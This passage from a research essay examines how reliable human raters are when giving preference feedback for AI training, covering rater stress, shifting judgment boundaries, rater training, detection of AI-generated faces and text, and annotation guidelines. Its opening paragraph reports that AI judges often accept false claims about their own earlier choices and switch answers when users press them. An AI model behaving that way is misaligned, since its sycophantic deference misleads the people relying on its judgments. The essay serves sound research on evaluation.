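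Replacing human raters with AI judges helped with some of these problems but not others. Wu told fifteen language models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human raters because their earlier reply, including their reasons, was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The typical model also switched about 91% of the time when a user correctly stated its choice but said that the other answer was much better.

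### Tired raters and rarer harms

Raters' preferences may also shift in a predictable direction over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could cause this. Raters who spend weeks reading distressing conversations may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over replies that move on to practical advice. If 20% of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this bias.

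Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data showing that it happens. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who remove violent or abusive material, and much less is known about people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would look for the expected style in published models, but they acknowledge that it couldn't show where the style came from.

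To test whether what raters read affects their later choices, researchers would need to know who made each choice, when, and what that person had read beforehand. The hypothesis predicts that choices will shift with exposure even after accounting for changes in the topics, the model and the instructions. An experiment would be more convincing: a developer could randomly assign raters to read neutral or distressing material and then give everyone the same pairs, although this would need ethical review. Even a positive result wouldn't mean that stressed raters had lost the concept of helpfulness, since they might have given comfort more weight.

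Judgments can also shift without any stress. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the dots were blue at first, but for some participants the researchers gradually made blue dots rare. These participants began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

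Training is supposed to make harmful answers rare. Raters who label answers as harmful or harmless might therefore start to flag milder and milder ones, and a developer could conclude that the model had stopped improving when only the raters' boundary had moved. Raters who choose the more harmful of two answers should be less vulnerable, but Levari and colleagues didn't test comparisons. (People who grade AI answers can also change their criteria deliberately, as they see more examples.)

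The participants knew what blue is as well as anyone does, yet the boundary they drew for it shifted. A shifting boundary is therefore poor evidence that a rater doesn't know what harm is.

### Modeling the noise

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that a better statistical model could account for all of this instability. It could, for instance, give each rater a separate σ, so that erratic raters count for less, and estimate how much the order of the answers affects each choice. This is often reasonable for constructed preferences. If a rater picks A over B three times out of four, 75% fairly describes a weak preference, and a reward model can learn from it.

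But a model can't easily correct for a rater's inconsistency if raters see each pair only once. It has to estimate their noise from how often they disagree with other people, so it may treat a steady but unusual reading of "helpful" as guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues add that different kinds of instability need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no view, but improve the question if its wording influenced the answer. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce better reward models.

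Keeping only the most consistent raters could make a preference dataset worse. Suppose half of a developer's raters try to judge honesty, find it difficult, and make the same choice 75% of the time when they see a pair again. The other half judge by length and make the same choice 95% of the time. If the developer keeps only raters who repeat at least 85% of their choices, she will remove everyone who was trying to judge honesty.

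## Does teaching the concept before rating make judgments better?

The developer could teach all the raters what honesty is before they start, instead of removing the inconsistent ones. Employers have long done something similar with people who assess staff and job candidates. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed what is now called frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared standard through definitions, graded examples, practice and feedback. It was an alternative to warning raters about common errors, which had produced inconsistent results.

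### Forty-five minutes with a trainer

A typical training session lasts about 45 minutes. Suppose a small group will judge managers on five qualities, including decisiveness, leadership and interpersonal sensitivity. The trainer first reads the definition of each quality and the descriptions attached to points on the rating scale. She then describes how managers behave at different levels of each quality. For example, a good leader might state the purpose of a meeting and ask the employee for ideas.

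Next, the group watches a practice video of a manager who is good at some of these qualities and bad at others. Everyone scores the manager, then the group shares and discusses the scores. The trainer then gives a target score for each quality and explains why the manager deserves it. Experienced assessors set the targets by scoring the video separately and then agreeing on a figure, though their agreement doesn't guarantee that the figure is right. Researchers test the training by checking how close people's scores for new videos come to targets set the same way.

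In *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined the early experiments and found that training improved accuracy by an average of d = 0.83. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a d of 0.83 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined more than four times as many studies and found a smaller effect, d = 0.50, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. That is still a respectable gain for 45 minutes of training.

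In several experiments with this protocol, the control group also heard the definitions, but then watched a general video about assessing performance. So when trained raters do better than such a group, the examples, practice and discussion must have added something beyond the definitions. A developer who trains raters with only a page of definitions may miss that benefit.

All these studies measured ratings on a scale, not choices between two options. Still, the results collected by Roch and colleagues suggest that training helped raters tell stronger performers from weaker ones, an ability that raters also need when they compare answers. One of the measures of accuracy that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the target scores across the people judged. As with the eye doctors' rankings, strictness doesn't affect the correlation, so raters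 becoming equally strict can't explain this gain. That change alone would make scores more accurate without changing which of two managers a rater prefers. It would be better to test the ability by having trained raters choose between two videos.

### One page about chicks

Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks soon after they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers examine a tiny structure inside the chick's vent, and people used to think this took years of practice to learn.

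Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a very experienced chick sexer and condensed the essentials into one page of instructions. The page described where to look and what shape to look for, usually a bulge in males and a flat or hollow structure in females. Novices judged photographs correctly about 60% of the time before reading the page and 84% of the time afterward. Professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs.

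The novices learned most of what they needed for the photographs from one page of instructions, without any practice, though they couldn't yet match professionals, who sort live birds at great speed. They already knew what male and female chicks were and could tell a bulge from a hollow. They just didn't know that the shape was related to the chick's sex. Few criteria in preference feedback depend so heavily on one visible feature, so this is probably close to the best that a page of instructions can do.

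### Faces that seem more human than human ones

AI-generated faces are a better test of teaching an unfamiliar concept. They are new, so most people have never learned to recognize them, and the researchers know which faces are real because they know where each image came from. The raters understand the question but can't tell which faces are AI-generated, much as Putnam understood what an elm was but couldn't identify one.

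Most of these experiments use StyleGAN, a family of face generators. Each has two neural networks, one that produces faces and one that distinguishes them from real photographs. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer tell its faces from real ones.

Most people can't tell AI-generated faces from real ones, and some do worse than if they guessed. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than real white faces. The people who made the most errors were the most confident.

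People who do worse than chance must be picking up on something real and misinterpreting it. AI faces tend to be closer than real faces to the average face, which makes them more proportional and less memorable. People often assume the opposite, that an odd-looking face is AI-generated. According to the British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real*, participants relied on how memorable and familiar a face was, which misled them, and ignored symmetry, which would have helped. They correctly treated attractiveness as a sign of AI.

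Miller and colleagues also gave a computer the attributes that people said they had used, such as proportionality and lighting. The computer classified the faces with 94% accuracy, according to the University of Southampton's account of a later project. People could therefore perceive most of what they needed. They could see that one face was more proportional than another, but they didn't know that this suggested it was AI-generated.

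### Looking for flaws

One remedy is to teach people what mistakes AI makes. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. In a training session of about five minutes, they showed people fake faces and pointed out the flaws in each, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. The trainees then judged ten faces, found out after each one whether they were right, and looked at the flaws again. The test used new faces.

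In the version of the test closest to preference feedback, people saw a real face and a fake one side by side and chose the fake. Ordinary people without training were right 42% of the time. A separate, trained group was right 48% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing.

The rise from 42% to 48% was a success, even though the raters still did no better than guessing. At 42%, they were reliably wrong, so a reward model trained on their answers would have learned to score fake faces as more real than photographs. At 48%, it would have learned very little, which is better than learning that error.

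Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. They were right 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. Untrained super-recognizers did better than trained ordinary people, so choosing raters who were good at recognizing faces helped more than five minutes of teaching. The training improved both groups by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognizers weren't already relying on the flaws, since otherwise they should have gained less from hearing about them.

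Motivation may explain part of the super-recognizers' advantage. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues) found that super-recognizers beat a typical sample by 15% but a group of motivated, higher-performing volunteers by only 7%. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that combining several people's answers improved accuracy for super-recognizers but not for ordinary people. We would expect this if ordinary people rely on the same misleading proxy.

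When people saw one face at a time, training again took ordinary people from below chance to chance, once Gray and colleagues separated the ability to tell the faces apart from the tendency to call them real or fake. The share of fakes they spotted rose from 31% without training to 51% with it, but this overstates how much their ability improved. Untrained people tended to call any face real, and trained people no longer did. Anyone who says "fake" more often will catch more fakes and also mislabel more real faces. This tendency doesn't affect the score when people judge pairs, because exactly one face in each pair is fake.

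### When everyone looks fake

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues show how training can increase suspicion as well as skill. They divided 237 people into three groups. One learned about three kinds of flaw, another saw real faces followed by fakes that resembled them, and the third did both. Everyone judged 32 faces before training and 32 more after each of two training sessions.

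Overall accuracy rose from 58% to 65% after the first session and slipped to 63% after the second. Half the fakes came from StyleGAN3, which had also produced the training examples. The other half came from the older StyleGAN2, but the researchers used faces without obvious flaws. For all three groups together, the published averages imply that people called the following shares of faces fake:

| Faces | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
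|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes from StyleGAN3 | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| Fakes from StyleGAN2 | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| Real faces | 36% | 41% | 43% |

Before training, people couldn't tell StyleGAN2 fakes from real faces: they called the fakes "fake" no more often than the real ones. After one session, they called the fakes "fake" 18 percentage points more often than real faces. The training had shown no StyleGAN2 faces, so the skill carried over to some extent. A second session didn't widen the gap, and people called slightly more real faces fake.

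Among people who did well at the start, accuracy on real faces fell most for those who had learned only about flaws, from 76% to 54% after two sessions. In the other two groups, it fell from about 78% to about 71%. People who score unusually well on one test often score lower on the next, which may explain the smaller drops but not why the group that learned only about flaws fell further.

Chen and colleagues blame the training materials. The people who learned only about flaws saw no real faces during training, so they couldn't learn which oddities also occur in ordinary photographs. Similarly, raters trained only on examples of dishonest answers may flag too many honest ones when they label answers one at a time. This should be less of a problem when they compare answers.

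Flaws are also unreliable to teach. A middle tooth is good evidence that a face is fake, but normal teeth are hardly any evidence that it is real. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the psychologist Amy Dawel adds that the generators are improving and that fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious mistakes. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three kinds of training brought people to around 60% accuracy, which was not significantly better than the 51% accuracy of untrained people.

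### Reading the face as a whole

Two programs published in 2026 teach people about overall qualities of faces instead. They also deal with the false assumptions that people start with.

In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, Seabrooke, Pattni and colleagues tested a program called DISCERN-AI in four experiments with 661 people. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the full program takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts. The first reverses the misleading cues by explaining that proportionate, familiar faces are more likely to be AI and memorable ones more likely to be real. The second adds cues people tend to overlook, such as the polished quality of many AI images. The third teaches people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help tell AI faces from real ones.

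The planned design also included practice. Each block would focus on one cue and mix real and AI faces. Participants would guess whether each face was real or AI, then find out whether they were right. A control group would play Tetris for the same length of time.

In all four experiments, people did worse than chance without the training and better than chance with it. Two of them used a shorter version of the training and retested people 20 days later, when they were still above chance. The University of Southampton also reports that people identified more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes, so they hadn't just become more suspicious.

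Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) gave people less explicit help in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that 45 volunteers rated about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Each face was labelled as human or AI, but the volunteers had to work out for themselves which qualities went with which label.

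Before and after training, the volunteers took tests with new faces. In one test, they saw two human faces and one AI face and had to pick the AI face. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, and every volunteer improved. Guessing would produce 33%, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those for pairs. On Thurstone's simplest assumptions, 40% with three faces corresponds to about 56% with two, and 80% to about 88%.

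This is far better than the 48% that ordinary people reached in the experiment by Gray and colleagues, although both teams used StyleGAN3. The volunteers were slightly above chance before training, whereas untrained people in the Gray experiment were below it, and the two experiments used different faces and participants. Still, the volunteers improved much more.

Dawel and colleagues had another group take the test twice without training, which ruled out practice alone as the reason for the improvement. After training, the volunteers' confidence also began to match their accuracy. A Canadian team repeated the training online with similar success. MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, puts that team's gain at nearly 30% in less than an hour.

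DISCERN-AI teaches people whether each cue suggests an AI face or a real one, while Dawel and colleagues let people discover this themselves. The two programs used different faces and tests, so we can't tell which method is better. But both drew people's attention to qualities they could already see, and both let them learn from faces labeled as AI or real. A volunteer who rates a hundred labeled faces for symmetry has a good chance of noticing that the AI faces are more symmetrical, even if she had assumed the opposite.

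It is unclear how long these lessons will be useful. Each program used faces from one version of StyleGAN, and The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans* reports that the team will next test whether the training transfers to newer generators. Dawel and colleagues think overall qualities may be a more durable guide than visible flaws, because generators systematically tend toward the average, but they acknowledge that the cues may change with other models. If they do, the training itself could make raters confidently wrong again.

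### Who wrote this story?

Brief training has been less successful with AI-generated text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to read five texts each (stories, news articles or recipes) and judge whether a person or a machine wrote them. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

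Like the people who judged faces, many had the wrong idea about what to look for. Some thought that AI had terrible grammar, although GPT-3 wrote fluently. One worker read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and took this for a human touch that a machine wouldn't understand. Others cited the same feature, such as formal language, as evidence for opposite conclusions.

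Clark and colleagues then gave new groups of workers one of three kinds of training:

- Instructions told them to pay attention to repetition and factual accuracy, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could be misleading. Accuracy was 52%.
- Examples gave them three practice texts to judge, each followed by the right answer and a short explanation. Accuracy was 55%.
- Comparisons gave them three practice pairs, each with a human and a machine text that began from the same prompt, again with answers and explanations. Accuracy was 53%.

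Only the examples significantly improved accuracy overall, but the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Most of the gain came from stories, where accuracy rose from 48% to 57%, perhaps because the examples showed people that a machine could write something that seemed creative.

The training with examples, which used three practice questions, did change what people paid attention to. In a sample of their explanations, comments about the content of the text rose from 25% to 50% of the total, while comments about its form fell from 47% to 33%. This shift didn't improve their accuracy much. Their confidence increased far more, with the share of answers they marked as "definitely" human or machine rising from about 50% to 65%.

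People can learn to recognize AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages and asked which of the two a human had written. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had written the other by continuing the same original text. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants after each pair whether they were right. They didn't explain any cues to either group.

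The participants who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Their odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. Without feedback, people didn't improve, and they were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain. A few of them were consistently wrong, which suggests that they were following a rule that led to the wrong answer. Nobody in the feedback group did this, presumably because they soon learned to drop such rules.

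Milička and colleagues also have evidence about one of these rules: many participants seem to have assumed that the more readable passage was the human one. Before each choice, participants said which passage was easier to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when the human passage was more readable. With feedback, they were about three times as high. So people given feedback came to rely less on readability, although nobody told them to.

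These passages may have been unusually easy to learn from. In one, a mycologist says that his life is full of mushrooms, that he loves mushrooms, and that he loves their smell, shape and colors. The researchers had set the model to choose its most probable continuation every time, which encourages this sort of repetition. Most participants were also highly educated volunteers, and many belonged to a pool of people interested in language experiments.

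Some people have learned to recognize AI text without formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had annotators label 300 English articles as human or AI-written. Five annotators who often used language models for writing misjudged only one article by majority vote, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI text to disguise it. The annotators relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features.

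These annotators got no feedback during the experiment, but they had probably had a lot of it before. People who ask ChatGPT for a paragraph know that ChatGPT wrote it. After a year of this, they have seen hundreds of labeled examples, far more than the three that Clark and colleagues could fit into a short task. People who are sensitive to style may also be more likely to become good at recognizing AI-generated text, as with the super-recognizers.

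The text had changed too. GPT-3 imitated whatever it was given, whereas later chatbots tend to have a recognizable style that readers can learn. This may be why feedback helped readers with GPT-4o after examples had barely helped with GPT-3. The same readers might have to start again with models whose style is different or harder to notice.

### What the successful training had

In each of the clearest successes, the trainer knew the right answer without having to ask anyone's opinion. A chick grows up to be a hen or a rooster, and a face comes from a camera or from a generator. Frame-of-reference training has to make do with experts' target scores. A developer training raters to judge honesty is somewhere in between. She can take an accurate answer about tax law, insert a false claim, and know for certain which version is worse. But raters who learn to catch her inserted errors may not catch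 the errors that a model makes by itself, just as people who learn about middle teeth may not recognize a flawless fake. (Even the researchers who taught chess grandmasters concepts found inside the program AlphaZero could check the grandmasters' moves against the program's.)

Teaching also requires a cue that works. One page of instructions was enough for sexing chicks because the shape of one small structure shows the sex in most cases. The six qualities of faces were individually weaker cues but useful together. But Clark and colleagues advised people to look for repetition and factual errors, which a reader can't easily find in a hundred words of fiction by a fluent model, even when encouraged to look carefully.

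The evidence on practice and feedback is less consistent. More examples seem to help, since people gained little from three texts and much more from 17 pairs or a hundred faces. But Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Nightingale and Farid (2022) in which people learned about rendering flaws and then got feedback on each of 128 faces. They were about 10% more accurate than people without the training, yet they didn't improve during the test. Perhaps they kept looking for flaws that many of the faces didn't have. People learn from feedback that they were wrong but not why, so it helps most when they are already looking at something informative. Rating every face for symmetry and memorability may have ensured that they were.

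Finally, the most effective programs replaced people's existing proxy with a better one. Giving up a bad proxy isn't enough: in the experiment by Gray and colleagues, ordinary people were fooled less often by realistic faces, but this only brought them to 48%, since they had nothing reliable to go by instead. Participants in DISCERN-AI learned that their assumption about memorable faces was backwards, which removed a source of error and gave them a useful cue.

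To decide what to teach, a developer could first give her raters a few dozen pairs for which she knows the right answer. If they score well below 50%, they are probably following a proxy that leads them to the wrong answer, and she should find out what it is before writing any instructions. If they score about 50%, they may need a cue they don't yet have. But she should look at each rater's score as well as the average, because the average will also be about 50% if half the raters are usually right and half are usually wrong. In that case, only the second half needs correcting.

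## When does teaching raters do harm or only produce agreement?

Researchers who taught people to spot AI-generated faces could check whether their lessons worked, because they knew where each picture came from. A teacher who trains raters to judge leadership or hatefulness has no such check, and may only be teaching them to agree with her. A definition can also change people's answers without making them consistent, and asking people to explain a good judgment can make it worse.

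### Who sets the true score?

The target scores in frame-of-reference training, which researchers call "true scores", are other people's opinions. Several studies used the same two videos, each of a manager meeting an employee. Three graduate students in psychology, who had about three years' experience as assessors, set the target scores. The students gave the weaker manager 2.7 out of 5 for leadership and the stronger one 3.7.

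Sulsky and Balzer criticized true scores in 1988, pointing out that researchers define them in different ways and that experts often disagree. Researchers also say they want to know how well the manager really did, but they record the figure a panel settled on. The three students had been through assessor training themselves. If it had led them to mistake bluntness for leadership, a trainee who picked up the same mistake would have counted as more accurate.

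Researchers can study training without using true scores by asking whether it helps raters tell two managers apart. In four pooled experiments with 471 students, the difference between the managers accounted for 55% of the variation in trained raters' scores and 34% in untrained raters' scores. Trained raters gave the weaker manager lower scores than untrained raters did, while both groups scored the stronger manager about the same. This suggests training made raters more sensitive to poor performance. But earlier assessors had decided which manager was weaker, and two managers can also differ in age or attractiveness, which might affect their scores.

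Raising agreement can make a group of raters less accurate. The 101 independent raters were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right 98% of the time. Suppose a trainer teaches them to pick the answer with more caveats, which is the more honest answer in 60% of pairs, and they follow this rule 95% of the time. Each rater is still right 59% of the time (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05), but they now rely on the same proxy, so their majority is right on only 60% of pairs. They also agree far more often, so a trainer who checks only agreement will think the training worked.

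### One view or many

Developers sometimes need raters to agree. A social media company that removes hateful posts wants its moderators to apply one policy, whatever they think of it. But a researcher studying which posts people find hateful wants raters to give their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They consider neither superior, but argue that dataset creators should choose one. Most haven't, so their data neither capture a range of views nor consistently reflect a single one.

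To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other using detailed guidelines.

| Task | Average agreement | Kappa |
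|---|---|---|
| Give a personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The 73.9% agreement is only about seven points above the level expected by chance, which is about 67% because the kappa implies that about four in five labels fell into the same category. The short definition didn't help, and the people who had it disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their own views. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement.

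This shows that people with detailed guidelines applied them in much the same way, but not that the guidelines pick out hateful posts. A rule to label a post hateful whenever it contains a word from a fixed list would probably produce even higher agreement, but it would miss every hateful post without those words.

This objection hardly applies to the social media company. Its criterion is its own policy, so a moderator who follows the policy correctly has made no mistake, and disagreement is a sign that someone misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. The objection does apply to a developer who treats the labels as evidence of what is hateful, for example by training a model on them and then claiming that it recognizes hate.

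Written guidelines let outsiders see and dispute the view that raters applied, which Röttger and colleagues count as an advantage. But somebody has to choose that view, and may do so without the people it affects most. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black raters are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If non-Black raters also wrote the guidelines, training could make their bias the standard.

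Descriptive data have the opposite problem, because the labels alone don't distinguish a real difference of views from a misreading.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record not only a label for each item but also which guideline they applied. Suppose two raters call an answer harmful, one because it gives dangerous medical advice and the other because they think it reveals someone's address. If the answer contains no address, the raters agree partly by luck, and a developer couldn't tell this from the labels alone.

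### What a definition changes

A definition had also failed in an earlier study. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) gave 56 people 20 German tweets about the European refugee crisis. For each tweet, participants said whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers randomly chose 25 participants to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

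People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. They also gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and banning 96% of the time. Ross and colleagues infer that people who saw the definition had partly brought their own opinions into line with it. That may be so, but the definition was also Twitter's rule about what users may not post, so someone who had just decided that a tweet broke the rule might say that Twitter should ban it without having changed their opinion.

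The definition did not make people consistent. Ross and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. The researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

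Their example of a hard case is the claim that "the refugees will live off our money". Twitter's definition prohibited, among other things, directly attacking people because of their national origin. One reader could call the sentence an attack on refugees and another an unfair generalization about them. Both would have understood the definition, which leaves open what counts as an attack.

But the definition hardly changed which tweets seemed worse. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of people in each group who called it hate speech, and the two sets of shares correlated at 0.895. As with the eye doctors, raters may agree more about the order than about the boundary, though these are group averages, and individuals may have ranked the tweets quite differently. Ross and colleagues suggest treating hatefulness as a matter of degree. If a developer only needs to know which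 of two posts is more hateful, a definition that moves the boundary may not help her much.

### Patterns in the examples

Detailed guidelines usually include examples, and people can learn unintended patterns from them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions for testing language models. Crowd workers had written the questions after reading instructions that contained a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset shared one pattern of wording, and about 60% of the questions the workers wrote followed the same pattern.

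One set of questions was meant to test whether models know how long events usually last. All three sample questions contained the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although the workers could have written "the duration" or "how much time".

To test whether "how long" is simply the natural way to ask, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions with and without samples. The students used "how long" in 68% of the questions they wrote with samples and 38% of those they wrote without. For another task, samples raised the use of "What is the name" from 8% to 32%. The test was small, but it suggests that people already prefer certain phrases and that samples make the preference much stronger.

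These patterns affected the models too. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the common wording. The smaller models scored about 25% lower on questions without that wording than on questions with it, and the larger models scored about 8% lower.

The crowd workers were writing questions, not rating answers, so we can't assume that raters copy patterns to the same extent. But a trainer could easily teach raters a proxy in the same way. Suppose she shows them six pairs of answers, and the more honest answer in each pair happens to open by admitting uncertainty. Raters may learn to look for that opening, and a model trained on their choices may learn to write it.

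Simply adding examples may not help. In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples, and Parmar and colleagues note that these datasets had relatively many examples. They recommend giving each worker a different random selection from a large, varied pool. For raters, that pool should include honest answers that sound confident and dishonest ones that sound modest.

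### Jam and wine

Trainers often ask raters to explain their judgments, for instance when a group discusses a practice video. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that this can do harm. They compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams, and half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Those who wrote down reasons agreed less with the experts.

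In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each of the two results. The first is that people who look for reasons may find weak ones and base their choices on them. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* gives the example of a car buyer, who can justify the purchase more easily by the car's gas mileage than by its sporty image. Having to give reasons can thus lead people to a proxy. The second explanation is that people who evaluate every attribute find something good and something bad about each option, so the options come to seem more alike. In Thurstone's formula, this would shrink the difference between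 μA and μB and bring choices closer to a coin toss.

We can't easily say that the students who gave reasons about jam were wrong, because a student who disagrees with an expert may just have different taste. The experts' ratings have the same weakness as the trainers' true scores. In a later paper, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) consider the objection that people's attitudes may be better informed after thinking about their reasons. They reply that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, but they describe this as an assumption. The assumption is reasonable for jam but not for tax law, where most people have no good first impression for analysis to spoil.

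Describing an experience can also interfere with memory of it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996), people who didn't drink wine, untrained regular drinkers, and trained experts tasted a red wine and later tried to recognize it. Some people in each group described the wine in between. Describing it made recognition worse only for the untrained regular drinkers.

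Melcher and Schooler predicted harm where people can perceive more than they can put into words. The regular drinkers had learned to taste differences but had no vocabulary for them. The experts had both skills. The people who didn't drink wine had neither, so they had little to lose.

Later support for these findings has been uneven. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel present the jam experiment in a teaching video, where the average correlation with the experts was nearly 0.60 for the control group and less than 0.20 for people who gave reasons. The video is a demonstration for students, and the original experiment seems never to have had a large preregistered replication. The evidence for verbal overshadowing is stronger for faces. Alonga et al. confirmed in *Registered Replication Report* that describing a person can make people worse at recognizing that person.

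The question remains open for wine. In a later experiment, *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, 24 experts and 24 novices memorized smells, and half of the participants also named them. The experts remembered wines better than the novices, but their advantage was unrelated to how well they named the wines. This fits the idea that people can learn to perceive differences without learning words for them. But the experiment did not include regular drinkers without training, the only group Melcher and Schooler had found to be at risk.

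If their result is right, a developer should be most careful with raters who have learned to recognize a quality but not to describe it. If people who can rank two dives but not explain the ranking had to give a reason before each choice, they might start judging by the size of the splash. Asking for the reason afterward would keep it from affecting that choice, but they might still be thinking about the splash when they judged the next pair.

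### Teaching people to suit the algorithm

A developer can also teach raters to choose in the way her algorithm assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, collecting a coin earns 1, hitting a sheep loses 50, and an ordinary move loses 1. People learned the scoring by playing, then compared pairs of short clips. The learning algorithm had to infer the scoring from their choices alone.

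To do this, the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about how people turn the scoring into choices. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the score so far. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, in which the van has lost fewer of the points it could have earned with perfect driving.

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, and each clip shows three ordinary moves. In clip A, it picks up a coin and ends up six moves away, with a score of −2. In clip B, it finds no coin but ends up two moves away, with a score of −3. Clip A has the higher partial return, but clip B has less regret, because the van can still finish with 46 points after clip B and with at most 43 after clip A (−2, then five moves at −1, then 50). If someone picks B because the van is nearly there, an algorithm that assumes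 people choose by partial return will infer that they don't care much about coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow one rule or the other. In the first experiment, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret. This requires the true scoring, which a developer wouldn't have. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

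| Method | Choices matching partial return: control → influenced | Choices matching regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training clearly changed how people chose, and even the question about immediate outcomes had some effect. But the training groups had only ten people each after the researchers removed those who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. They removed nine people each from the control and partial-return groups but only one from the regret group, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

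The training also had mixed success when people moved to a new game, set in space with different scoring. Choices matching partial return rose from 60% in the control group to 86% in the trained group, but choices matching regret stayed at about 73%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a second game tired people out.

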